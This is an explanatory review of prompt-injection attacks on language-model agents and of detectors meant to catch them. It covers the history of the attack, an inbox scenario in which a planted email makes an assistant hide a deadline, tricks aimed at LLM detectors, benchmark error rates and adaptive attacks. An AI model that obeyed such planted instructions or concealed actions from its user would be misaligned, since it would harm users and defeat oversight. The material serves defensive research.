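# Prompt-injection detectors and model resistance: how robust they are, and whether capability helps

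## What prompt injection is and where it can be stopped

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of one from its user or its operator (whoever runs the software, such as the company behind a mail assistant). The attacker needs only a way to get text into that input, without a password or access to the machine. The harm depends on what the model can do, so the risk is greatest with agents, which are language models that act through tools, for example by sending mail, running code or operating a browser.

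### One email from start to finish

A user asks an assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of several messages. One warns of a contract deadline that will cost the user money if missed. Another looks like ordinary marketing, but an attacker wrote it, and it contains an instruction to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows the instruction and gives the user a summary of everything else.

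Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built this scenario for a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The researchers deliberately chose a harmful action close to the agent's normal work. A mail assistant marks messages as read all day, so the action would hardly stand out in a log. The user sees only the final answer, and the only trace of the attack there is something missing. Most agents keep a history of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that it is too long and complex for people to inspect in practice.

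The attacker in this example controls only the body of one email. The competitors had an advantage over a real sender because they could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking a stranger's inbox would first have to find out or guess what tools the assistant has and how it refers to the message in question.

### Instructions and data in one stream

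A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any tool output, such as emails, in a single sequence. Developers wrap each part in labels called role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The tags also indicate how much authority each part has. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model is supposed to treat tool output only as information, not as instructions.

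Researchers can partly measure whether a model keeps to these labels internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to read a model's internal activity and tell which role the model assigns to each token. The training passages were identical except for the tags around them, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights are public. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and 83% when every tag was removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the same passages still registered as reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%, which means the style of the text had outweighed the label.

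In the inbox example, this would mean that the model can mistake a sentence in the marketing email for the user's request because it is phrased like one, even though its tag marks it as tool output. Ye and colleagues also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% in the least confused group to 70% in the most confused. This is a correlation, and the method works only on models whose internals researchers can access.

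Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command.

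Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against expecting a cure like the one for SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no separate channel for instructions, only a next token to predict, and that the flaw may therefore never be fully fixed. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C thinks this one cannot, and he tells organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job. His claim is an argument from how present models work, not a proof, and he hedges it ("a good chance").

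### From direct to indirect injection

Several people found the flaw in 2022. The security start-up Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events. The first academic paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), came from Preamble in early September. It tested GPT-3 and three much smaller models on 40 inputs written by hand, each of which told the model to give a wrong label to the item it was classifying. By the paper's measure, the attack worked 42.5% of the time on BERT, one of the small models, and 67.5% of the time on the other two small models.

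A week later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, obeyed the sentence instead. Willison explained that this mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and strangers' text into one string. Soon afterwards, people attacked a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people made it repeat embarrassing phrases until it shut down. Willison had at first hoped for a fix like parameterised queries, with the instructions in one slot and the data in another. Within days, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably. In April 2023 he added to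 the original post that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models then available.

In all these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly, which is called direct injection. Early research treated it as the whole problem. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) found in *Ignore Previous Prompt* that people with little skill could use it on GPT-3 to hijack the task or extract the operator's hidden instructions.

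Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks in which the hostile instruction sits in material the model reads while it works, such as an email, a file, a web page or a tool result. The user is the victim, and the attacker may never touch the system. An attacker can leave the text on a web page for a search to bring in, send it by email, or coax a user into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat even when they were invisible to the human visitor. David C describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his own CV telling the model to approve it.

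### Injection and jailbreaking

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreaker tries to get past the safety rules trained into the model, usually to make it produce something its developer forbids, and this need not involve a third party. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces.

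The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are still used inconsistently. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the security vendor Pillar Security, notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The attacks themselves also overlap somewhat, because a user can try to get past a safety rule by writing a message that imitates the operator's system prompt, which Ye and colleagues count as injection.

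This difference matters to anybody who buys or tests a defence, because a filter trained to detect requests for dangerous content could do very well on a test full of jailbreaks and still fail to flag the email about the deadline. That email contains nothing forbidden. Marking a message as read is harmless in itself, and is wrong here only because the user never asked for it.

### A detector, and the model's own resistance

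The attack on the inbox could fail at two points inside the AI. One is a detector, which is any component that judges whether an input contains a prompt injection. It can check each message from the mail tool before the assistant reads it. If it flags the marketing email, the software can drop that message or warn the user, and the deadline still appears in the summary. Some detectors, called text classifiers, are small language models fine-tuned to output an injection score. Others, called LLM detectors, ask a general-purpose language model whether the input contains an injection. A third kind, called an activation probe, runs beside the assistant. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity while the model processes the email, rather than the text itself.

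An injection can also be stopped at the assistant. If there is no detector, or the detector has passed the email, the model may still treat the planted instruction as part of a marketing message and report the deadline. Model resistance is how rarely the model obeys an injection when no detector is present, and developers train for it. Ye and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two possible reasons for a refusal. The model may perceive that the text came from a tool, in which case the wording should not matter, or it may recognise a kind of attack from its training. Testing only with familiar attacks does not show which reason applies, though only perceiving the source would carry over to an attack nobody has seen before.

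Operators can also limit what the agent can do. David C would rely more on such fixed safeguards than on keeping hostile text away from the model. He recommends that a model have no more privileges than a stranger while it processes that stranger's email. In the inbox example, this rule could stop the assistant from marking the deadline email as read, but not from leaving it out of the summary, because that requires no tool.

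### What the rates count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without details of the attempts, the setting and the attacker. In the competition, 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in each of the 37 scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one of the models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate also depends on what counts as success. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and keep it out of the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and about half of those met the second condition.

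Two rates measure a detector's errors. The false-negative rate is the share of injections it misses, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Most detectors produce a score and the operator picks the cutoff, so lowering one rate usually raises the other. When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make many of the alarms false. For example, if ten emails in an inbox of 1,000 contain injections, a detector with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch nine of the ten but also flag about ten harmless emails, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

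These rates also depend on whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static attack is written in advance and not changed in response to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is revised to beat that particular defence. A fixed list of static attacks is easy to run and repeat, and it gives a fair idea of how a defence copes with attackers who do not know it is there, but it cannot show what happens once somebody starts probing. Static attacks can still be effective. The replayed attacks were fixed texts, most of them first used against other models, and they succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than the competitors' live attempts did, because the set included only attacks that had already worked somewhere.

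Three questions about a defended agent are easy to confuse: whether the detector catches injections, whether an attacker can deliberately fool the detector, and whether the acting model obeys the injections that get through. A detector might catch nearly every injection in a standard collection and still be easy to fool. Willison's September 2022 post includes an example from Marco Buono, who asked a language model to judge whether an injection had taken place. The text it was judging included a line addressed to the detector, and the model answered that no injection had taken place. An LLM detector has to read hostile text to judge it, so it is open to the same attack as the assistant it protects.

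An injection that gets past the detector can still fail, because the model may not follow it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of injections and the model, tested alone, follows 5%. If the two failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get through both. But if the detector misses every injection that the model would follow, 5% still succeed and the detector adds no protection. Testing the two separately can't distinguish these cases, so the detector and model also have to be attacked together.

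### Capability, size, date and training

Capability here means general skill, as measured by benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) or MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects). A developer's newest model often scores higher on these benchmarks than its predecessor, but it is often also larger and has had more training against injection. If it resists attacks better, any of these differences could be the reason. These factors can vary separately. Two copies of one model, only one of which has had extra security training, may score about the same on GPQA Diamond but differ considerably in how well they resist injection, and a small recent model can outscore a large old one. To credit capability with an improvement, an experiment has to vary capability while holding the other factors roughly constant, which is hard with commercial models whose size and training are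 secret.

Greater capability could make an assistant more or less resistant to prompt injection. A more capable assistant may be better at recognizing that a marketing email has no authority to give orders about the user's other mail, but it is also better at carrying out orders. Greshake and colleagues noticed in early 2023 that an attacker might not have to script the steps of an attack, because a model given only a goal could work out the rest. Similarly, a more capable LLM detector may be better both at recognizing a disguised instruction and at understanding and following an instruction addressed to the detector itself.

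## Text classifiers: how they decide, false alarms, and failure on unfamiliar data

A text classifier is usually the easiest detector to add to an agent, because an operator can place it between the agent and its tools without changing either.

### From an email to a verdict

Suppose a text classifier screens the marketing email from the inbox example before the assistant reads it. The software first splits the email into tokens and puts a special token at the front. Many of these classifiers accept at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly 400 English words, so a longer email has to be processed in pieces called windows. If the operator doesn't divide the email this way, the software usually cuts off everything past the limit, so an instruction near the end never reaches the classifier.

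Each window passes through an encoder, a language model built for reading text and not for writing it. A chat model works out each token from the ones before it, whereas in an encoder every token can draw on all the others in the window, on both sides. After the last layer, the special token at the front holds a summary of the window as a list of numbers. A small final layer turns that summary into two values, *a* for injection and *b* for harmless, and the score is

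score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

which always lies between 0 and 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, for example, the score is 0.95. The software takes the highest score of any window as the score of the whole email and compares it with a threshold, typically 0.5. If the score is above the threshold, the classifier flags the email.

Developers build such a classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained text encoder on thousands of examples labelled "injection" or "harmless". Training raises the scores of the injections and lowers those of the harmless examples. Because only the labels guide training, the classifier can learn any pattern that separates the two groups, whether that is an instruction where none belongs or just the word "ignore".

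Most classifiers also don't receive the user's request, so they have to infer from the wording and surroundings whether an instruction is one the user wanted. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 released detectors, and only one, Sheltron, had an input that could hold the request. Including the request raised the share of harmless tool outputs that Sheltron flagged in a simulated customer-service agent from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so its training may not have covered it.

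Taking the highest window score makes false alarms more likely on long documents. If each harmless window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, a harmless document of ten windows has a chance of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports this effect for its own detector, DeFuse. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse caught nearly every injection at almost any length, but its false-alarm rate rose as documents grew. Length barely affected how well it ranked injections above harmless texts. At 2,000 words, its AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text) was still 0.998. A stricter threshold for longer documents can correct the false-alarm rate. Keeping that rate at 1% over ten independent windows requires a rate of about 0.1% per window.

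### Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI and PIGuard

The second version of security company ProtectAI's classifier, released in 2024, is a fine-tuned copy of DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 184 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *InjecGuard*, Li and Xiaogeng Liu (2024) used the same encoder for PIGuard, a classifier they first released as InjecGuard. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in 2025 in two sizes, which it calls 86M and 22M. Zhuowen Liu's comparison of 15 detectors lists them at 279 million and 71 million parameters, probably because Meta's figures exclude the table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. All of these classifiers process 512 tokens at a time. They are also fast. In Li and Xiaogeng Liu's timings, PIGuard took 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o, a large commercial model, took nearly eight seconds.

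Only PIGuard's developers have published enough of the training data for outsiders to audit it. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. The injections include 435 that GPT-4o-mini wrote in formats the public sets covered poorly, such as CSV files and logs. About a fifth of the examples are attacks, a far larger share than in any real inbox. This is one reason a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that an email is hostile.

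The published accuracy figures are hard to compare. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that ProtectAI reports results on a private test set that others cannot check, and that Meta's figures for Prompt Guard 2 cover malicious prompts in general. Li and Liu ran several detectors on the same data. ProtectAI's classifier caught 49% of the injections and passed 86% of the harmless texts, while PIGuard caught 77% and also passed 86%. GPT-4o, which they asked for a verdict, caught 79% and passed 91%. Meta's first Prompt Guard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, caught 97% but passed only 27% of the harmless texts. PIGuard is Li and Liu's own product, and part of their test came from BIPIA, a benchmark that also supplied some of PIGuard's training data.

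### The threshold, and what happens when attacks are rare

The more the scores of injections and harmless texts overlap, the more injections an operator has to let through to avoid false alarms. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three-quarters of the injections in a simulated agent's tool outputs, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections. A few harmless outputs scored as high as almost all of the injections, so no threshold could have kept both false alarms and missed injections low.

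The inbox of 1,000 emails held one injection per 100 messages. When attacks are rarer than that, false alarms outnumber real ones far more heavily. Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain injections, and its detector catches 95% of injections with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if *p* is the share of documents that contain an injection,

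share of alarms that are real = (*p* × detection rate) / (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of all its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Catching more injections hardly helps, because even if a detector caught all 100 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 99% of its alarms would still be false. Few of the classifiers in this section have shown a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% on any data, and a test set of a few hundred harmless texts is too small to establish one.

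*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common false alarms are in practice. The researchers, several of whom work at Perplexity, started with web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's detector had flagged about 603,000 pages, and a search for 25 suspicious text patterns supplied roughly another 550,000. The researchers removed duplicates and had three frontier models vote on each page twice. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, got at least four of the six votes for containing a working injection. Even if the detector had flagged all of those pages, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been real. The voting models make mistakes too, so this is an estimate.

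The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it drops the document, the user may lose something the task needed. If it asks a person to check, somebody has to read thousands of harmless documents to find a few dozen attacks. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) set their limit for false alarms at 1%, citing operators' reports that users ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate.

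### Over-defence

Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. If a programmer asks whether he can ignore a warning in his code, ProtectAI's classifier flags the question. Li and Liu examined the classifier's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each word, and found them concentrated on "ignore".

They built a test called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by how often they occur in known injections and in ordinary requests, and kept those that were much more common in the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences around the remaining words, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 43% of these sentences and Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99%. Lakera Guard flagged 12% and Llama Guard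 3 flagged under 1%, but they caught only 53% and 28% of real injections, so their false-alarm rates are low partly because they flag few inputs of any kind.

PIGuard's developers tried to stop their classifier from flagging harmless text just because it contained certain words. They fed every token in the vocabulary to an early version of the classifier, one at a time. A single word cannot be an injection, so any token the classifier flagged was one it had learned to associate with injections. The developers had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens, added the texts to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and detection of injections improved slightly, from 76% to 77%. A standard method for reducing a classifier's reliance on such words did almost as well on NotInject but cut detection to 66%.

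Li and Liu did not train PIGuard on NotInject, but the corrective texts closely resemble it. The same model generated both, apparently from the same prompt, by building harmless sentences around suspicious words. PIGuard may have learned to accept that kind of sentence but not harmless text in general.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim trained three classifiers, two of them neural networks, and collected 1,472 harmless texts that talk about security or resemble attacks. They curated 600 of these themselves and took 872 from public collections. When they added harmless lookalikes to the training data, both neural networks' false alarms almost vanished on the curated texts, but a large share remained on the public ones, and adding more lookalikes did not help. The lookalikes resembled the curated texts, and the benefit seems to have been limited to texts like those. Training on lookalikes that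 match the public texts might still reduce the remaining false alarms, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

Detector papers often report F1, a single number that combines the share of injections caught with the share of alarms that are real, where 1 is perfect. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but still flagged about a third of the public texts. They tried every threshold between 0 and 1 for each classifier. None gave an F1 of at least 0.95 together with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on these texts, and at the most favourable settings the rate was still between 23% and 28%. They chose difficult texts, so a classifier would raise far fewer false alarms in a mail assistant, but perhaps not in a security team's assistant, which processes text about attacks all day.

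Formatting can also trigger false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the passages that Liu took from README files, the pages that introduce software projects. Most of these passages contained tables, badges and links but no instructions. When Liu stripped the markup and left the words, the rate fell to 5.6%.

### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

Developers usually test a classifier by pooling several datasets, holding back part of the pool and training on the rest. The held-back texts are new to the classifier but come from the same sources as the training texts. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this lets a classifier recognise a text's source instead of the attack. If one dataset contains only jailbreaks and another only old business emails, a classifier can label every text correctly just by recognising the emails.

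Fomin's alternative is leave-one-dataset-out testing, an existing method that he applied to whole datasets of attacks. It trains the classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. He used 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract passwords, indirect injections and ordinary text. After he merged two near-identical datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. Fomin's own classifiers were activation probes, not text classifiers, but both kinds learn from labelled examples and can pick up the same shortcuts.

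A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means it ranked a harmless text as more suspicious than an attack about 9% of the time, up from 0.4%. Across four models, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. It also varied by dataset. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on a mixed set of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, from 99.5% to 79.4% on a set of password-extraction attempts, and by only 1.2 points on a third set. Results also depended on the underlying model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller model, caught none.

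To find the shortcuts, Fomin then trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. He checked how each feature's weight in the classifier changed when he removed one dataset at a time. A feature that detects attacks in general should keep its weight whichever dataset is missing, so he counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if removing a single dataset cut its weight by at least half. Of the 50 features with the most weight on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, 44% were.

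The 28% depends on the cutoff used to define a shortcut, and stricter and looser cutoffs give figures from 14% to 56%. It also does not explain the lost accuracy, and Fomin does not claim that it does. When he removed the 14 features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. He tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions that best identify a dataset, and the best of them gained 0.7 points. A separate classifier could name the dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the information a shortcut needs is present. Nobody has yet shown what a detector would look like without that information.

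Fomin also ran released detectors on indirect injections planted in material such as emails, code and tables. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.4% on harmless text. Llama Guard caught 27.4%, but it is a general safety filter built to catch harmful requests, and it caught 97.4% of those. ProtectAI's classifier caught 8.0% of the injections. Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.1% when Fomin asked it for a verdict, though other wordings of the question caught more. deepset's classifier caught nearly all of the injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Fomin's own probe caught 66.7% on datasets not used to train it, with a false-positive rate of 6.8%. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rate to 3.7% and the share caught to 53.1%. Fomin chose the datasets, and he works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

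### What carries over to a working agent

Agents mostly read records, lists and confirmations from their tools, but few detector benchmarks contain such text. Liu generated some with AgentDojo, which simulates workplace, travel, banking and chat tools, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks in the environment, ran the same calls again and labelled any output that changed as injected. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so he put InjecAgent's instructions into product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

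The table gives his results for the three detectors described above and for Horizon-Labs, a 2026 classifier trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions. The false-positive rates are at each detector's default threshold. The detection rates are at a threshold where the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench |
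|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

Across 15 detectors, the ranking on BIPIA had practically no relation to the ranking on AgentDojo (a correlation of 0.01). PIGuard, for example, ranked first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Even between the two simulated agents, the rankings by attacks caught were only weakly related. The rankings by false alarms were much more consistent (a correlation of 0.67), so an operator who measures false alarms on one agent can expect a similar order on another.

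Classifiers' false-alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted their rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a harmless message confirming a password change. Because an agent reads several outputs per task and one false alarm can stop the work, ProtectAI's classifier would have interrupted 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack.

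Liu argues that a detector works on texts that look like its training examples. PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which contain 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. Liu tested PIGuard only on attacks from the other half, but these come from the same generator and sit in the same kinds of documents. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 inside τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on an attack's wording did not help when the attack appeared in an unfamiliar kind of document. Horizon-Labs did best on both simulated agents, and Liu found none of the attacks from those tests in the five training sources he checked.

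The comparison within PIGuard is the best-controlled evidence for this, because only the attack changes, but it covers only nine unseen attacks. The Horizon-Labs evidence is weaker because that classifier also differs from the others in size, age and design. Liu's work is a single-author preprint with released code. An AI assistant wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction. Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and another position might have favoured other detectors.

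Classifier size explains little of the difference in performance here. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model beat the larger one on BIPIA and τ-bench but lost to it on AgentDojo. Sheltron, with 68 million parameters, caught 95.2% of the τ-bench injections, while Prismor, with 1.5 billion, caught 15.2%.

Some BIPIA injections ask the model to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request, and nearly every detector missed most of them. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, the best detector caught 39% and the rest caught at most 20%. The planted instruction in the marketing email is similarly mild.

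### Thresholds chosen after seeing the test

A developer can make a detector look better by picking a different threshold for each benchmark. For example, a detector might score harmless emails around 0.1 and injected emails around 0.4, but harmless code around 0.6 and injected code around 0.9. A threshold of 0.25 separates the emails and one of 0.75 separates the code, so the developer can report 100% accuracy on both. An agent that reads both through the same detector has only one threshold. At 0.5, this detector would miss every injected email and flag every harmless piece of code.

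Goehausen and Sousa identify this practice and undisclosed thresholds as a systematic weakness of published evaluations. They propose choosing one threshold for 16 public benchmarks together, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and reporting every result at that threshold. Their argument is sound, but they work for Constellation Network and use the method to compare a detector called Gate, apparently their own company's, with commercial rivals. In those comparisons, they reset Gate's threshold on each dataset to match the rival's published false-positive rate. They concede that this slightly inflates Gate's results, because they choose the threshold on the same texts they score.

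Thresholds can also be unstable when nobody is trying to make a detector look good. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and used validation data to set the threshold each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 on the held-out test barely changed. An operator who retrains a classifier and keeps the old threshold could therefore get a very different detector. Liu's detection rates are somewhat generous because he set each 1% threshold using the harmless texts in the test itself, whereas a real operator would have to set it beforehand.

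AUC does not require choosing a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compared several detector families on familiar and unfamiliar data. No family performed best in every setting, and those that ranked texts best did not always perform best at a low false-positive rate.

### Real web pages

Most benchmarks contain attacks that researchers wrote, and their harmless texts often come from a different source. *BrowseSafe++* largely avoids both problems. It has 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector gains nothing from recognising the topic or the source. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a page that the browser agent encountered in use. Chen and colleagues kept the injection's wording and had a model rewrite the rest of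 the page to remove private information. The pages cover 12 kinds of website, from news articles to forums and shared documents, and 24 types of attack. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, and most of these are English injections on pages in other languages.

Some browser agents read a page as HTML, while others read a plain version in Markdown, the accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use), or a screenshot. *BrowseSafe++* provides all four forms and checks that the injection remains in each.

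Chen and colleagues used part of the benchmark to train their own text classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Its training penalises ordinary errors and adds a further penalty whenever an attacked page does not score higher than its clean version by a set margin. On HTML, the classifier reached an F1 of 98.3 out of 100 with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. F1 was lower and the false-positive rate higher on Markdown (93.3 and 7.4%) and on the accessibility tree (93.0 and 5.8%). The researchers also prompted 16 general-purpose and specialised models to classify the pages. Of these, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, had the highest F1, about 91 to 92, but flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged under 5% of harmless pages and had an F1 between 84 and 87.

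These results don't show that a tiny classifier is better at this than a frontier model, because BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same process that produced the 9,175 test pairs, while the frontier models had one prompt and no training on these pages. By Fomin's standard, this is only the easy test, and how BrowseSafe-Guard would do on another company's pages is unknown. The benchmark may also be somewhat easy for every model tested. Each injection in it either came from an earlier benchmark or was flagged by a detector or a list of text patterns, and the voting models then had to agree on it, so attacks that no current model recognises are missing.

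The format of the page made a large difference to some detectors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 of 78.4 on its best text version and 37.5 on screenshots. In Markdown, models missed more of the subtler attacks, such as false claims about which tools are available. Detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three such types, and by 4 points for attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions. Models also caught different attacks in different versions. Flagging a page if gpt-oss-20b raised an alarm on any of the three text versions increased detection from 73.7% to 87.7%, but this rule also lets through false alarms from any version.

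Detection and resistance were only loosely connected on the same pages. Chen and colleagues had 15 of the models carry out the user's task on each attacked page, and another model judged whether they had followed the injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on almost 20% of pages, but that figure depends on a broad definition of following. In a smaller test with seven agents, an attack counted only if it met a goal fixed in advance. The original injections succeeded on 2% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and on no more than 4% against any agent. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, attacks succeeded on between 31% and 95% of tasks, depending on the agent.

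## Detectors that use a language model's judgement or internal activity

A general-purpose language model has learned from far more text than the labelled examples used to train a text classifier. A detector can use that learning by prompting the model to judge whether a text contains an injection, checking whether the model still completes a trivial task when given the text, or measuring the model's internal activity while it processes the text.

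### Asking a model for a verdict

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses off-the-shelf LLMs as detectors, with no extra training. Before the assistant receives the marketing email from the inbox example, PromptArmor sends it to a second model and asks whether the email contains an injection. If the answer is yes, the second model also copies out the injected passage. A short program then finds that passage in the email and deletes it. Models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy text, so the program matches the words in order and ignores the characters between them. The assistant receives the rest of the email and can still finish the user's task.

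Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's simulated agents, using 629 attack cases that each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. The agents ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers used four fixed attacks from AgentDojo and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked.

| Detector | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
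| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| ProtectAI's text classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% |

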